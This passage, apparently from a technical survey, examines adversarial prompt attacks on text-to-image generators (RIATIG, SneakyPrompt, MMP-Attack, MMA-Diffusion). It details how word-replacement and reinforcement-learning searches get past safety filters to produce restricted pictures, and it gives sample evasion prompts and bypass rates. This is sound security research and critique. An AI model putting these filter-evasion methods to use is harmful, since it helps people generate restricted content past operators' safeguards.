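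The final clean-up tries prepositions in different positions and keeps the most fluent version. It also replaces heavy misspellings with lighter ones, because a generator with a fixed word list treats "parnikg" and "paking" as the same unknown word. This reasoning applies to older generators but not to CLIP, whose tokenizer usually splits two misspellings into different fragments. For black-box targets, Liu and colleagues checked misspellings against the 2.2 million words of GloVe, a public set of word vectors, but this check can't determine how a particular generator splits them.

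### Results with white-box access

The three white-box targets are generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, trained only on the COCO collection of captioned photographs. Liu and colleagues made ten prompts for each. They judged success with ViLT, a separate model that matches pictures with captions. ViLT ranked the target's description and 99 random captions by how well they fitted the generated picture.

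| Generator | Right caption first | Right caption in top three | Text similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.24 | 523 |
| DM-GAN | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.27 | 420 |
| DF-GAN | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.34 | 559 |

The fourth column, which the paper labels "semantic distance", holds the cosine similarity between prompt and description, so lower values mean less similar texts. The values come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, not the CLIP encoder used in the search. DM-GAN's last two values match those of a very different generator in the black-box results to two decimals. One pair is probably a copying error, more likely DM-GAN's, because the other pair appears again elsewhere in the paper.

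Using ViLT avoids grading the attack with the model that guided it, but the test is lenient. Given 99 random captions as alternatives, ViLT will usually rank the clock-tower caption first for a picture of any clock on any building, so a pass shows that the general subject is right but is little evidence that the details are.

Liu and colleagues compared RIATIG with five earlier methods, none of which succeeded on these three generators. They attribute the failures to the generators' small, English-only training data, which leaves invented and foreign words without a meaning.

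### Results with black-box access

The named black-box targets are OpenAI's DALL-E and DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. DALL-E and Imagen had no public interface, so Liu and colleagues attacked public imitations instead, DALL-E mini and a re-implementation of Imagen. Only the DALL-E 2 result is for a commercial service. The table gives the number of prompts, out of ten, for which ViLT ranked the right caption first.

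| Method | DALL-E mini | DALL-E 2 | Imagen (re-implementation) | Text similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIATIG | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.23–0.27 | 420–872 |
| Words joined from several languages | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.39–0.46 | 4,931–6,815 |
| Words that resemble a type of name | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.14–0.17 | 5,608–6,139 |
| Gibberish from DALL-E 2's own pictures | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.16–0.18 | 5,074–5,285 |
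| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06–0.09 | 982–1,116 |
| TextFooler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16–0.18 | 1,848–2,625 |

Millière proposed the second and third methods, and Daras and Dimakis proposed the fourth. The last two were not meant to produce a chosen picture: TextFooler was built to fool text classifiers, and the look-alike letters only disturb a picture. Their scores of zero are therefore not very informative. RIATIG beat the strongest competitor by one prompt on DALL-E mini and one on DALL-E 2. Its advantage is clearer in perplexity, which Liu and colleagues measured with the language model GPT-2.

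Ten prompts are a small sample, since a method that works 74 percent of the time would still succeed on all ten about once in twenty attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore made 50 more prompts for each of two generators. ViLT ranked the right caption first for 42 of them on DF-GAN and for 45 on DALL-E mini, so the success rate remained high. Perplexity did not stay as low, rising from 559 to 838 on DF-GAN and from 420 to 641 on DALL-E mini.

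In a further test, Liu and colleagues allowed only random insertions, swaps and deletions of characters, and none of ten attempts on DALL-E mini succeeded, even by the top-three standard. Nine succeeded with word replacements from Word2vec, but only four with replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that lists synonyms. Loose associations therefore seem to work better than strict synonyms. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reason is Word2vec's larger vocabulary.

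RIATIG's replacements are neighbours of the target's own words, so the attack, like MMP-Attack's suffixes, may mostly be hinting at the target in other words. A fair control would generate images from a few hundred sentences made of such neighbours, without the evolution, and keep the best. The paper doesn't include one. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this, in experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that required each prompt to stay close to an unrelated harmless sentence and banned words related to the target. Under these rules, RIATIG's search produced the target in at least one of ten images for 4.6 percent of prompts when it replaced words and 2.9 percent when it added them, compared with 44.8 and 35.1 percent for their own gradient method. They attribute RIATIG's results to its lack of gradients, but the rules also removed its best source of replacements, and the comparison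 doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### How many pictures the search needs

Liu and colleagues do not report how many queries their attack used. Based on the population sizes, it needs at least 300 images for the first round and 50 for each later one, not counting any deletion tests. In *UPAM*, a rival team, Peng, Ke and Liu (2024), built a harder target by adding a list of banned words and a CLIP-based image checker to public stand-ins for the same three generators. Their "forbidden" subjects were ten harmless ones from COCO, including clocks, kites and pizzas. In the longer version of that work, *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 354 to 472 queries per RIATIG prompt on these subjects. At the original population sizes, that is enough for the first round and at most three more, so they may have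 run a smaller or shorter search than Liu and colleagues did.

With both filters in place, RIATIG succeeded for fewer than one prompt in ten, compared with almost every prompt without them on the same test. An image checker is especially hard for this attack to evade because the search favors images that closely match the target, which are the same images the checker is meant to detect. Peng and colleagues limited each search to ten minutes, which may have prevented some successes. But the average search lasted only 354 to 485 seconds. If every failed search had run to the limit, the average would have been above 540 seconds, so many searches ended on their own without finding a prompt that passed the test.

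Randomness in the pictures also makes the search harder, because a candidate may survive a round on the strength of one lucky picture. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VerifyPrompt*, give this as a reason why genetic searches often fail to settle on a solution. Their own genetic search had a different purpose, finding prompts that mislead only one generator, and used roughly 990 to 1,560 queries. Liu and colleagues checked for lucky pictures by running the same prompts ten times on each of the three black-box targets. The right caption was among ViLT's top three every time, so the success of the finished prompts, at least, was not due to chance.

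### What the results say about transfer

RIATIG uses CLIP's image encoder to score the images the target model returns, and CLIP's text encoder to check that the prompt is far enough from the description. It does not use CLIP as a surrogate for the target's own text encoder. On DALL-E mini and the Imagen re-implementation, the search queried the model it was attacking and kept the prompts that worked on it. Nineteen successes out of twenty on those two systems are therefore no evidence that a prompt tuned on one model works on another.

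DALL-E 2 is the exception. OpenAI gave each account only 15 free credits, too few for a search, so Liu and colleagues searched on a public re-creation from LAION, a group that releases open datasets and models. They then submitted ten finished prompts to OpenAI's service, and all ten worked. According to its page, LAION's *conditioned prior*, the component that turns a text into a CLIP image embedding, re-creates one part of the DALL-E 2 paper and is not OpenAI's product. The prompts thus transferred between two separately trained systems. But the attackers had a complete surrogate generator and could inspect its pictures at every step. An attacker with only a surrogate text encoder gets no such feedback, and we cannot infer from RIATIG's result how well that attacker would do.

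### Different texts, similar pictures

Unlike the methods in the last two sections, RIATIG rejects prompts that are too close to the target prompt, yet it still produces the target image. MMA-Diffusion, by contrast, tries to match the target prompt's text embedding. Since both approaches work, the cosine similarity between two prompts cannot alone determine what the generator draws.

RIATIG and MMA-Diffusion conflict less than they seem to, because RIATIG requires only a minimum distance between embeddings. With a small $\eta$, a prompt could meet that requirement and still count as fairly close for MMA-Diffusion. The RIATIG paper gives no value for $\eta$ and measures the finished prompts with a different encoder, so their actual distance in CLIP's space is unknown. The paper also describes only one of its six targets, DALL-E 2, as using CLIP. Distance in CLIP's space has limited relevance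 for a generator that encodes prompts with another network.

The rest of the conflict comes from the cosine itself, which reduces the relation between two vectors of several hundred numbers to a single number. If two prompts each have a cosine of 0.7 with the description of the clock tower, their cosine with each other can be anywhere from 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02 to 1. They may be nearly identical or share nothing except their similarity to the description, so a generator could draw the clock for one and a bowl of fruit for the other.

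In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, matching the target in CLIP's text encoder made success much more likely but did not guarantee it. RIATIG includes cases where an encoder rates two texts as dissimilar but their pictures still match, so a low cosine similarity between texts does not rule out the intended picture.

RIATIG also needs many queries because it limits how close a prompt can be to the target's text. A query-free attack can use that closeness as a substitute for seeing the picture, but RIATIG has to guide its search with the generated pictures. An attacker could instead avoid queries by aiming at the CLIP embedding of a reference picture, as MMP-Attack does, while keeping the prompt far from the target's text. Liu and colleagues did not try this.

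### Do the prompts deserve to be called natural?

RIATIG's prompts look far more like English, as measured by perplexity, than the invented words of its competitors. It is harder to say whether their scores of 420 to 872 are low in absolute terms, because the paper gives no figure for ordinary captions. For a rough comparison, *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 505 for the original prompts in I2P, a standard test set for safety measures, and 4,736 for the prompts of Ring-A-Bell. If its language model is comparable to GPT-2, RIATIG's prompts are about as predictable as the original I2P prompts or somewhat less so. I2P is a lenient standard, however, because people often don't type normal sentences into image generators, and a gibberish detector flagged 51 percent of its original prompts.

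Peng and colleagues also used GPT-2 and found average perplexities of 965 to 1,076 for RIATIG on the COCO subjects, which are higher, and so less favourable, than any figure in the original paper. They had a competing method and stood to gain from a poor result for RIATIG, but the RIATIG paper's larger samples had already given higher perplexities.

Spelling is the more obvious problem. Liu and colleagues checked their prompts with Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, which flagged errors in all but 20 percent of them. One that passed was "a fruit stand display with bananas and starlit skies", which reads like an ordinary prompt. Most of the published examples are more like "a holsel is on the side of evergeren". An operator who corrected spelling before generating an image would alter four prompts in five.

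Human readers can also easily understand many of the misspelt prompts. For the target "a clock is flying in the blue sky", the search produced "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe". Anyone who reads "a tran is passing through a villa ge" knows what picture to expect. Such prompts meet the requirement of a different meaning only because misspellings change the text embedding, even though a person still understands the same meaning. The measured text similarity of 0.23 to 0.27 therefore overstates how well the prompts would hide their subject from a human moderator. The paper reports no test with human readers.

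Most of these prompts are better described as "readable" than "natural." A minority, like the fruit stand prompt, are fully natural, and these are the ones operators should worry about, because neither a spelling checker nor a perplexity limit would flag them.

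## Reinforcement learning against closed filters in SneakyPrompt

SneakyPrompt, by Yang and colleagues, is designed to get past the kind of filters that stopped most of RIATIG's searches. It replaces only the words likely to trigger a filter, submits the changed prompt, and uses the target's response to choose the next replacement. It does this by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts itself to make high-reward actions more likely. The figures below come from the final version, for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, except where the text mentions the May 2023 preprint.

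### Few paid queries and a free surrogate

The attacker has black-box access to the target and can run a public CLIP model locally as often as needed. Because services usually charge per query, Yang and colleagues cap queries at 60 per source prompt by default. The surrogate CLIP model would presumably weed out weak candidates, so that the attacker pays only to test promising ones.

By default, SneakyPrompt runs the surrogate's text encoder only once, on the source prompt. It then sends every candidate prompt straight to the target and uses only CLIP's image encoder, to score the images that come back. The choice of surrogate therefore matters less than the term "surrogate encoder" suggests, although a variant of the attack that makes fewer queries to the target relies on it much more.

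Yang and colleagues use "one-time attack" for a search for a single picture and "reuse attack" for the later use of a saved prompt. They treat reuse as the normal case because it needs no new search.

### A boundary through a region of meaning

Yang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a drawing of text embedding space. Prompts that ask for a cat on a cushion fill a ball, and the filter's boundary cuts through it. "Cat" and "kitten" might both lie inside the ball on the blocked side, while "bicycle" lies on the permitted side but far outside the ball. The attack searches for prompts in the permitted part of the ball.

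Their measurements fit this drawing fairly well. They rescaled each filter's output so that a value above 0.5 means a block. The average output fell from 0.976 for the source prompts to 0.482 for the adversarial ones on a text classifier, and from 0.791 to 0.411 and from 0.885 to 0.473 on two image classifiers. The pictures' CLIP similarity to the source prompts fell much less, from 0.298 without a filter to between 0.267 and 0.289 with the filters that give graded scores. The adversarial prompts thus crossed the boundary by a small margin, as expected from a search that stops at the first acceptable result.

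The drawing oversimplifies the geometry. A word-list filter has no smooth boundary in embedding space, because changing one letter of "cat" can reverse its decision no matter how little the embedding moves. An image filter never receives the prompt, and the same prompt produces a different picture each time, so a prompt has some probability of being blocked rather than a fixed side of the boundary. The ball is also doubtful, because the MMP-Attack study found prompts about cats and dogs mixed together in CLIP's text space. These problems don't affect the default attack, which never computes where a candidate prompt lies.

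### The search on a prompt about a cat

Suppose an operator blocks pictures of cats, and the source prompt describes a tabby cat stretched out on a windowsill. SneakyPrompt first checks the prompt against a list of forbidden terms. If it finds none, it deletes each word in turn and selects the one whose removal most lowers a text classifier's score for blocked content, which in this example would be "cat".

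A small neural network, the policy, then assigns a probability to each possible replacement token and samples a few, by default three for each word removed. The tokens come from CLIP's vocabulary. The default setup uses only those of at most ten characters, which leaves 29,127 tokens, or about 25 trillion combinations of three. The attacker submits the new prompt and updates the policy based on the result, repeating until an image passes the filter and reaches a CLIP similarity of 0.26 with the source prompt.

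One prompt from such a search was "The tabby gregory faced wright stretched out lazily on the windowsill", for which DALL-E 2 drew a cat. In another, "glucose" replaced "cat" in a sentence about petting something adorable and little. In a third, "maintenance" replaced "dog" in a sentence that still mentioned a wet nose and an owner's hand. These examples, like "mowwly", come from tests with the researchers' own cat and dog filter on DALL-E 2.

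The rest of the sentence is a simpler explanation for the cat than a hidden feline meaning of "glucose". "Tabby" nearly names a cat, and the wet nose and the owner suggest a pet. Context probably also explains why RIATIG's "cassavas" on the side of a tower became a clock.

The results against a word list support this explanation. The search needed only 2.26 queries on average, and the pictures had an average similarity of 0.291 to the source prompts, close to the 0.298 of unfiltered pictures. The policy starts random and can't learn much from one or two rewards, so replacements chosen almost at random must often have been good enough.

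This also exposes a weakness of the score. It compares the picture with the whole source prompt, and the attacker has left most of that prompt unchanged. A picture of a dog on a windowsill could match much of the description and might reach 0.26 without showing a cat.

### The reward and the growing penalty

Let $p_t$ be the source prompt, $p_a$ the candidate that the attacker submits as query number $q$, and $Q$ the maximum number of queries. $M(p_a)$ is the returned picture, and $F$ equals 1 if the filter blocks and 0 if it does not. The reward is

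$$r_q = \begin{cases} \cos\big(M(p_a),\, p_t\big) & \text{if } F = 0,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if } F = 1,\end{cases}$$

where the cosine compares CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the source prompt. Readers who consult the preprint should know that Yang and colleagues reversed the two conditions in its pseudo-code, which rewards blocked prompts and penalises those that pass. The definition of an adversarial prompt in the same preprint has them the right way round.

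With $Q = 60$, a block on the first query costs about 0.002, a block on the 30th costs 0.05, and a block on the 60th costs 0.1. Failures early in the search therefore hardly count, while later ones push the policy away from its recent choices more strongly. After each query, the program takes one step to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -r_q \ln P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the tokens $C$ it has just tried. Suppose this was one in a million, so that $\ln P(C)$ is −13.8. If the picture passes and scores 0.25, the loss is 3.45, and the program reduces it by making those tokens more likely. If the filter blocks the prompt on the 30th query, the loss is −0.69, and the program reduces it further by making them less likely.

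Every picture that passes the filter earns a positive reward, even one of an empty windowsill with no cat. In the MMP-Attack study, pictures of the wrong object had an average CLIP similarity of 0.200 to a caption. If that is typical, a picture with the cat earns perhaps 0.06 to 0.1 more than one without it. The policy therefore learns mainly to repeat whatever got past the filter, and only weakly to prefer pictures of cats. Programmers often avoid this by subtracting the average reward, so that below-average results count as negative, but the published formula doesn't include this step.

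After five blocked queries in a row, the search selects one more word of the source prompt for replacement. It stops and returns the best prompt so far when 30 percent of the words are selected for replacement, or when the reward has not changed over three queries.

The pseudo-code for the last rule seems to contain a slip. It stops the search if

$$|r_{q-2} + r_q - 2r_{q-1}| < 0.0001 .$$

This quantity is zero when three rewards are equal and also when they change by equal steps, as the penalties for consecutive blocks do. If the first three queries are blocked, it is −1/600 − 3/600 + 4/600 = 0. A program that followed the rule exactly would stop after three consecutive blocks and never reach the five needed to widen the search. The program that produced the results may well have worked differently.

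### Results against six filters on Stable Diffusion

Yang and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts for restricted content and 100 prompts about cats or dogs. They added six filters to a Stable Diffusion model, one at a time. The second column of the table gives the share of unaltered source prompts that each filter blocked.

| Filter | Source prompts blocked | One-time bypass | Average queries |
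|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's original checker | 63% | 100% | 9.51 |
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.18 |
| Classifier on CLIP image embeddings | 82% | 100% | 22.28 |
| Cat and dog image classifier | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 |

The average bypass rate over the six filters was 96.37 percent, and the average search took 14.68 queries.

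These rates need careful reading because the final version of the paper changed what counts as a bypass. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues counted a prompt only if it passed the filter and its picture kept the intended meaning. In the final version, they count every prompt that passes and assess the meaning separately. This matters most for image filters. A picture passes a cat and dog classifier when the classifier finds neither animal. The attack may have fooled the classifier, or the animal may be missing from the picture, and the 99.43 percent rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

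The evidence that the content survived comes from FID, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ. Compared with a collection of real photographs of restricted content, unfiltered pictures from the source prompts had an FID of 113, and pictures of cats and dogs had an FID of 299. Pictures from the one-time attacks on the five filters for restricted content ranged from 129 to 184, so on the whole they resembled the intended content much more than unrelated pictures did. The 184 came from the text classifier, the filter that the attack passed least often, so the attack also lost the most content there. FID compares whole sets, so it can't show how many individual pictures kept their subject. Ratings by people would have shown this directly, but the paper reports none.

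The paper also does not specify whether the searches ran on all 200 prompts or only on those that a given filter had blocked. It defines a prompt as adversarial only if the filter blocks the source prompt. Stable Diffusion's original checker let through 37 percent of the source prompts unaltered, and if the 100 percent reported for that checker includes them, those successes are not due to the attack.

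Yang and colleagues conclude that filters with more parameters resist the attack better, but the evidence is thin. The text classifier is the largest, with 67 million parameters, and the hardest to pass, but it is the only large one in the comparison. The classifier on CLIP embeddings has about a tenth as many parameters as the ordinary image classifier, yet passing it took more queries. Their parameter counts also leave out CLIP's own image encoder, which has hundreds of millions of parameters and produces the embeddings that both the CLIP-based classifier and the original checker use.

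A further test added a rule that rejects any prompt containing a non-English word. The attackers then drew replacements from a list of 10,000 common English words. Averaged over the six filters, the one-time bypass rate hardly changed, at 95.6 percent, and the number of queries rose to 17.2. SneakyPrompt therefore does not depend on gibberish, although the invented words in the preprint suggested that it did. The same rule cut the one-time bypass rate of TextBugger, an older attack on text classifiers that swaps and alters letters, from 100 to 36.38 percent against the original checker, because TextBugger relies on unusual spellings.

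### How much the learning contributes

The paper compares SneakyPrompt with three simpler searches, three attacks on text classifiers, and prompts written by hand. It tests all of them against Stable Diffusion's original checker.

| Method | One-time bypass | Average queries | Reuse bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Random replacements | 100% | 1,094.05 | 61.35% |
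| Beam search | 87.42% | 405.26 | 46.31% |
| Greedy search | 78.21% | 189.38 | 37.14% |
| TextFooler | 99.20% | 27.56 | 29.01% |
| TextBugger | 100% | 41.45 | 38.65% |
| BAE | 93.57% | 43.31 | 26.85% |
| Hand-written, unrelated detail added | – | – | 33.30% |
| Hand-written from a template | – | – | 41.17% |

Greedy and beam search choose replacement tokens that bring the prompt's text embedding close to the source prompt's. Greedy search keeps one partial solution at a time, while beam search keeps three. BAE uses a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence. The first set of hand-written prompts comes from Rando and colleagues. The lower figure of 23.51 percent for their approach was from the preprint. Natalie Maus and colleagues' method searches for meaningless tokens without accounting for filters. It produced no usable picture in 5,000 queries.

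The most striking comparison is with random replacement, which needed 1,094 queries to SneakyPrompt's 9.51. Yang and colleagues attribute SneakyPrompt's low query counts to both reinforcement learning and early stopping, but they don't test the two separately. Learning can hardly explain a more than hundredfold difference, because the policy's first draws are as random as the random search's, and nine or ten queries give it only nine or ten numbers from which to learn about trillions of combinations.

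The random search's figure is also hard to reconcile with the word-list results, where near-random replacements produced an acceptable picture in about two queries. The original checker is stricter, but more than a third of the source prompts pass it unchanged, so a random search should need tens of queries at most. Perhaps the random search ran under different rules, since the preprint describes it as recording many candidates and returning the best one, which would take far more queries than stopping at the first acceptable one.

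Comparing SneakyPrompt with a random search that uses the same vocabulary and stopping rules would show how much reinforcement learning adds. Until someone runs that comparison, the results show that replacing a few words and checking the images works well against these filters, but they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning is necessary.

Greedy and beam search needed fewer queries than random replacement but passed the checker less often, presumably because their prompts imitated the source prompt more closely and were easier to detect.

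### Why saved prompts fail against some filters

When the attackers submitted saved prompts again, the result depended on what the filter examines.

| Filter | Unaltered source prompts that pass | Saved adversarial prompts that pass again |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0% | 100% |
| Text classifier | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's original checker | 37% | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 25% | 71.52% |
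| Classifier on CLIP image embeddings | 18% | 69.71% |
| Cat and dog image classifier | 19% | 59.25% |

The rate for text filters is 100 percent because a saved prompt has already passed once, and a text filter gives the same text the same decision until the operator changes the filter. An image filter, however, examines a new picture each time because the generator starts from new noise.

Suppose a filter blocks pictures whose similarity to "cat" exceeds 0.20, and the similarities of pictures from one prompt are normally distributed with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Each picture then has a 31 percent chance of passing. An attacker who submits the prompt ten times has about a 98 percent chance of getting at least one picture through, so the prompt looks successful, but its chance of passing on the next use is still 31 percent. If the mean is 0.19 instead, that chance is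 69 percent, which is about the rate that SneakyPrompt's saved prompts achieved against the original checker.

A one-time bypass against an image filter may be mostly luck, so the reuse rate is the better measure of a prompt. TextFooler got past the original checker for 99.20 percent of prompts in one-time attacks but only 29.01 percent on reuse, which is no better than the unaltered source prompts. SneakyPrompt's saved prompts beat the unaltered ones by 32 to 52 percentage points, depending on the image filter. The comparison is rough because the reuse rates leave out every prompt that never passed, but the gaps are too large for that omission to explain them all.

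Reusing the prompts also made the pictures less faithful. Against the original checker, the FID between the attack's pictures and unfiltered ones rose from 108 to 149. The search had selected the one-time pictures for their similarity to the source prompt, but the pictures from reused prompts went through no such selection.

When Yang and colleagues raised the attack's required CLIP similarity from 0.22 to 0.30, the one-time bypass rate stayed the same but the reuse rate fell, because more faithful pictures are easier to block. Allowing longer replacement tokens raised the reuse rate. They suggest that longer tokens dilute the source prompt. If so, the search automates something similar to adding unrelated details by hand.

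### Scoring the text instead of the picture

The cheaper variant of SneakyPrompt replaces the comparison between picture and text with one between two texts. Its similarity is

$$1 - \|\hat{E}(p_a) - \hat{E}(p_t)\|,$$

where $\hat{E}$ is the surrogate's text encoder and Yang and colleagues rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. The policy now trains locally, at no charge, until a candidate reaches a similarity of 0.60. Only then does the attacker query the target. If the prompt passes, the search ends, whatever the picture shows. If the filter blocks it, the policy receives the usual penalty and returns to local training.

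This version resembles the query-free attacks because it relies on the surrogate for the prompt's meaning and queries the target only to learn about the filter. The two rewards gave these results against Stable Diffusion's original checker.

| Measure | Reward from the picture | Reward from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries | 9.51 | 2.18 |
| One-time bypass | 100% | 96.42% |
| One-time FID to unfiltered pictures | 108 | 149 |
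| Reuse bypass | 69.35% | 55.25% |
| Reuse FID to unfiltered pictures | 149 | 165 |

The lower-query version uses about a quarter as many queries as the other, and its one-time bypass rate is only slightly lower. Its main drawback is image quality, with an FID on first use as high as the other version's on reuse. This would be expected when the search doesn't check the image, since a prompt can stay close to the source in text embedding and still lose its subject.

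The two versions differ in token length as well as reward. The version that needed fewer queries used replacement tokens of at most three characters, which leaves 625 tokens instead of 29,127. In tests of the default version, shorter tokens reduced both the reuse rate and the number of queries, so part of the gap in those two measures probably comes from the smaller vocabulary. Token length had little effect on FID in the same tests, so the loss of picture quality more likely comes from the reward.

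### DALL-E 2's own filter

Yang and colleagues attacked DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's public API, without knowing how its filter was designed. SneakyPrompt got past the filter with 57.15 percent of its prompts, and its searches took an average of 24.49 queries, with a standard deviation of 20.85. TextBugger succeeded with 1 percent of its prompts, and the other five methods they tried never succeeded.

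This result is more impressive than the higher rates on Stable Diffusion because SneakyPrompt had no real competitor here, while older methods also passed nearly every time on Stable Diffusion. A rate of 57.15 percent would correspond to 114.3 prompts out of 200, so it must come from repeated runs or a different number of prompts, but the paper doesn't specify which. It is also unclear whether the average of 24.49 queries includes failed searches. If it does, each success took about 43 queries.

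Saved prompts passed DALL-E 2's filter every time, which suggests that the filter judged the text. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, likewise conclude that DALL-E 2 relied on a list of banned terms and on similarity to sensitive content. Such a filter would help explain why TextFooler failed, since a banned word's synonyms are likely to be on the list or close in meaning to a term on it.

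Yang and colleagues write that the saved prompts continued to produce restricted pictures, but their FID measurements make this less certain than the perfect bypass rate suggests. The FID to real photographs of restricted content was 187 for pictures from one-time prompts and 243 for pictures from reused prompts. On the scale given above, 243 is closer to the score for cat and dog pictures (299) than to the score for unfiltered pictures from the source prompts (113). Part of the distance may come from differences in style between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and FID tends to be higher for small sets of pictures. Even so, many of the reused prompts may have passed the filter while producing little of what the source prompt described.

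The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that DALL-E 2's filter was the only closed one tested. Yang and colleagues agreed that testing more would have been better, but replied that many other services lacked a well-documented API or charged too much. Their results show that the attack worked on one commercial service at one time.

### Disclosure to OpenAI and Stability AI

Yang and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI and Stability AI. They contacted OpenAI through its online portal and by email but received no response. Stability AI discussed the findings with them in a video call and expressed interest in developing more robust filters together. The researchers released the code publicly but password-protected the sensitive pictures and some of the adversarial prompts.

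## How well the prompts transfer to other models

To measure transfer, researchers must finalize the prompts, then test them on a model that was not used in the search. Ideally, they change only one part of the system at a time.

### A different surrogate in SneakyPrompt

SneakyPrompt reports two attacks on Stable Diffusion with its original safety checker, one using the generator's own text encoder as the surrogate and the other using a different encoder.

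| Measure | Same encoder | Different encoder |
|---|---|---|
| One-time bypass | 100% | 100% |
| Average queries | 9.60 | 9.51 |
| FID to unfiltered pictures, first use | 97.25 | 108.31 |
| Reuse bypass | 68.87% | 69.35% |
| FID to unfiltered pictures, reuse | 143.88 | 148.64 |

The different encoder made the pictures somewhat less faithful and changed almost nothing else. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the search still had feedback from the target. The search continued until a prompt passed the target's own filter, so a bypass rate of 100 percent is possible with almost any surrogate. The surrogate mainly scored the returned pictures, and two CLIP models will usually both recognize a picture of a cat.

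The published comparison of encoders covers only the default version, which uses the picture reward. Testing the variant that compares text with text would have been more informative, because there the check on whether a candidate has kept its meaning depends on the surrogate alone. Switching from the picture reward to the text reward raised the first-use FID from 108 to 149, nearly four times the rise from switching encoders. Access to the target's pictures therefore probably matters more than which CLIP model scores them.

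### Between two versions of Stable Diffusion

MMP-Attack never queries a generator, so it allows a cleaner test of transfer. Yang and colleagues tuned 20 suffixes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on Stable Diffusion 2.1, then did the reverse. The two versions have separately trained text encoders.

The paper reports two success rates for transfer from version 1.4 to version 2.1: 50.4 percent in its introduction and 72.3 percent in a table of results. The table's rate is higher because it counts every picture in which the old object is gone, while the introduction's rate counts only those in which the new object also appears.

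| Tuned on | Tried on | Old object missing | Old object missing, new one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| 1.4 | 2.1 | 72.3% | 50.4% |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 2.1 | 1.4 | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Even after transfer, the suffixes did far better than QF-Attack's adapted genetic search had done with access to the target model's encoder (14.2 and 5.5 percent). The most common type of failure depended on the direction of transfer. When suffixes went from 1.4 to 2.1, about 22 percent of the pictures lost the original object, such as a car, without gaining the intended one, such as a bird. In the other direction this happened in only 4.5 percent of pictures, and in most failures the original object remained. With only 20 suffixes in each direction, a few that transferred poorly could account for much of this difference.

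Most of these suffixes contain a word such as "terrier" or "finch", so we would expect some transfer. It would be more surprising if "rwby migration reed mone" still produced birds on another encoder, but Yang and colleagues report averages over all the suffixes, which don't separate those that contain an animal's name from those that don't.

For commercial systems, they show two successful pictures from DALL-E 3 and several from Imagine Art. They give no success rates, so the examples show that transfer can happen but not how often. RIATIG's ten successes on DALL-E 2 are better evidence of how often it happens, but its attackers had a complete surrogate generator to practise on.

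### Newer generators behind the same filter

Li and colleagues retested five earlier attacks in August 2026 with 150 source prompts. Of these, 120 asked for adult content and 30 for violence and other restricted subjects. They tested each of three generators behind each of two prompt filters. Differences between generators behind the same filter must come from what happens after a prompt passes the filter.

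The figures below are for ShieldGemma, a language model that Google adapted to moderate content. They count prompts that passed the filter and whose single resulting picture was flagged by MHSC, an automatic detector. The PGJ attack has a language model reword the prompt in ordinary English and uses no surrogate encoder.

| Attack | Passed ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
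|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 32.00% | 30.00% | 12.67% | 7.33% |
| PGJ | 37.33% | 14.67% | 10.67% | 12.67% |
| Li and colleagues' own | 49.33% | 26.00% | 13.33% | 15.33% |

Of MMA-Diffusion's 150 prompts, 48 passed the filter. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45 of those 48 produced restricted content, but this result does not show transfer because Li and colleagues had tuned the prompts on that model's own encoder. The same 48 prompts produced restricted content 19 times on Stable Diffusion XL and 11 times on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

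Most of MMA-Diffusion's loss on 3.5 must have to do with its kind of prompt, because if the newer generators were simply worse at drawing restricted subjects, PGJ would have suffered too. PGJ's plain-English prompts succeeded 22 times on the oldest generator, 16 on XL and 19 on 3.5, a much smaller fall. This comparison is only a rough control, since the prompts that got past the filter did not come from the same sources in the two attacks. A second detector, Q16, confirms MMA-Diffusion's fall on 3.5 (from 28.00 to 6.67 percent) but shows a milder one on XL (to 19.33 percent).

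Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 both still contain CLIP ViT-L, the encoder on which Li and colleagues tuned MMA-Diffusion's prompts, so the loss can't be due to a missing surrogate. The newer generators receive the same vectors, but alongside vectors from other encoders, and process them with a different network.

Fluent prompts also transferred well in another test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, had language models write indirect descriptions of restricted scenes and kept the ones that worked on a filtered Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then gave the same prompts to Stable Diffusion 3 and to FLUX, a generator that relies mainly on T5. The success rate, measured by an automatic detector and averaged over four kinds of content with 100 source prompts each, fell from 78 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 69 percent on both of the other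 models.

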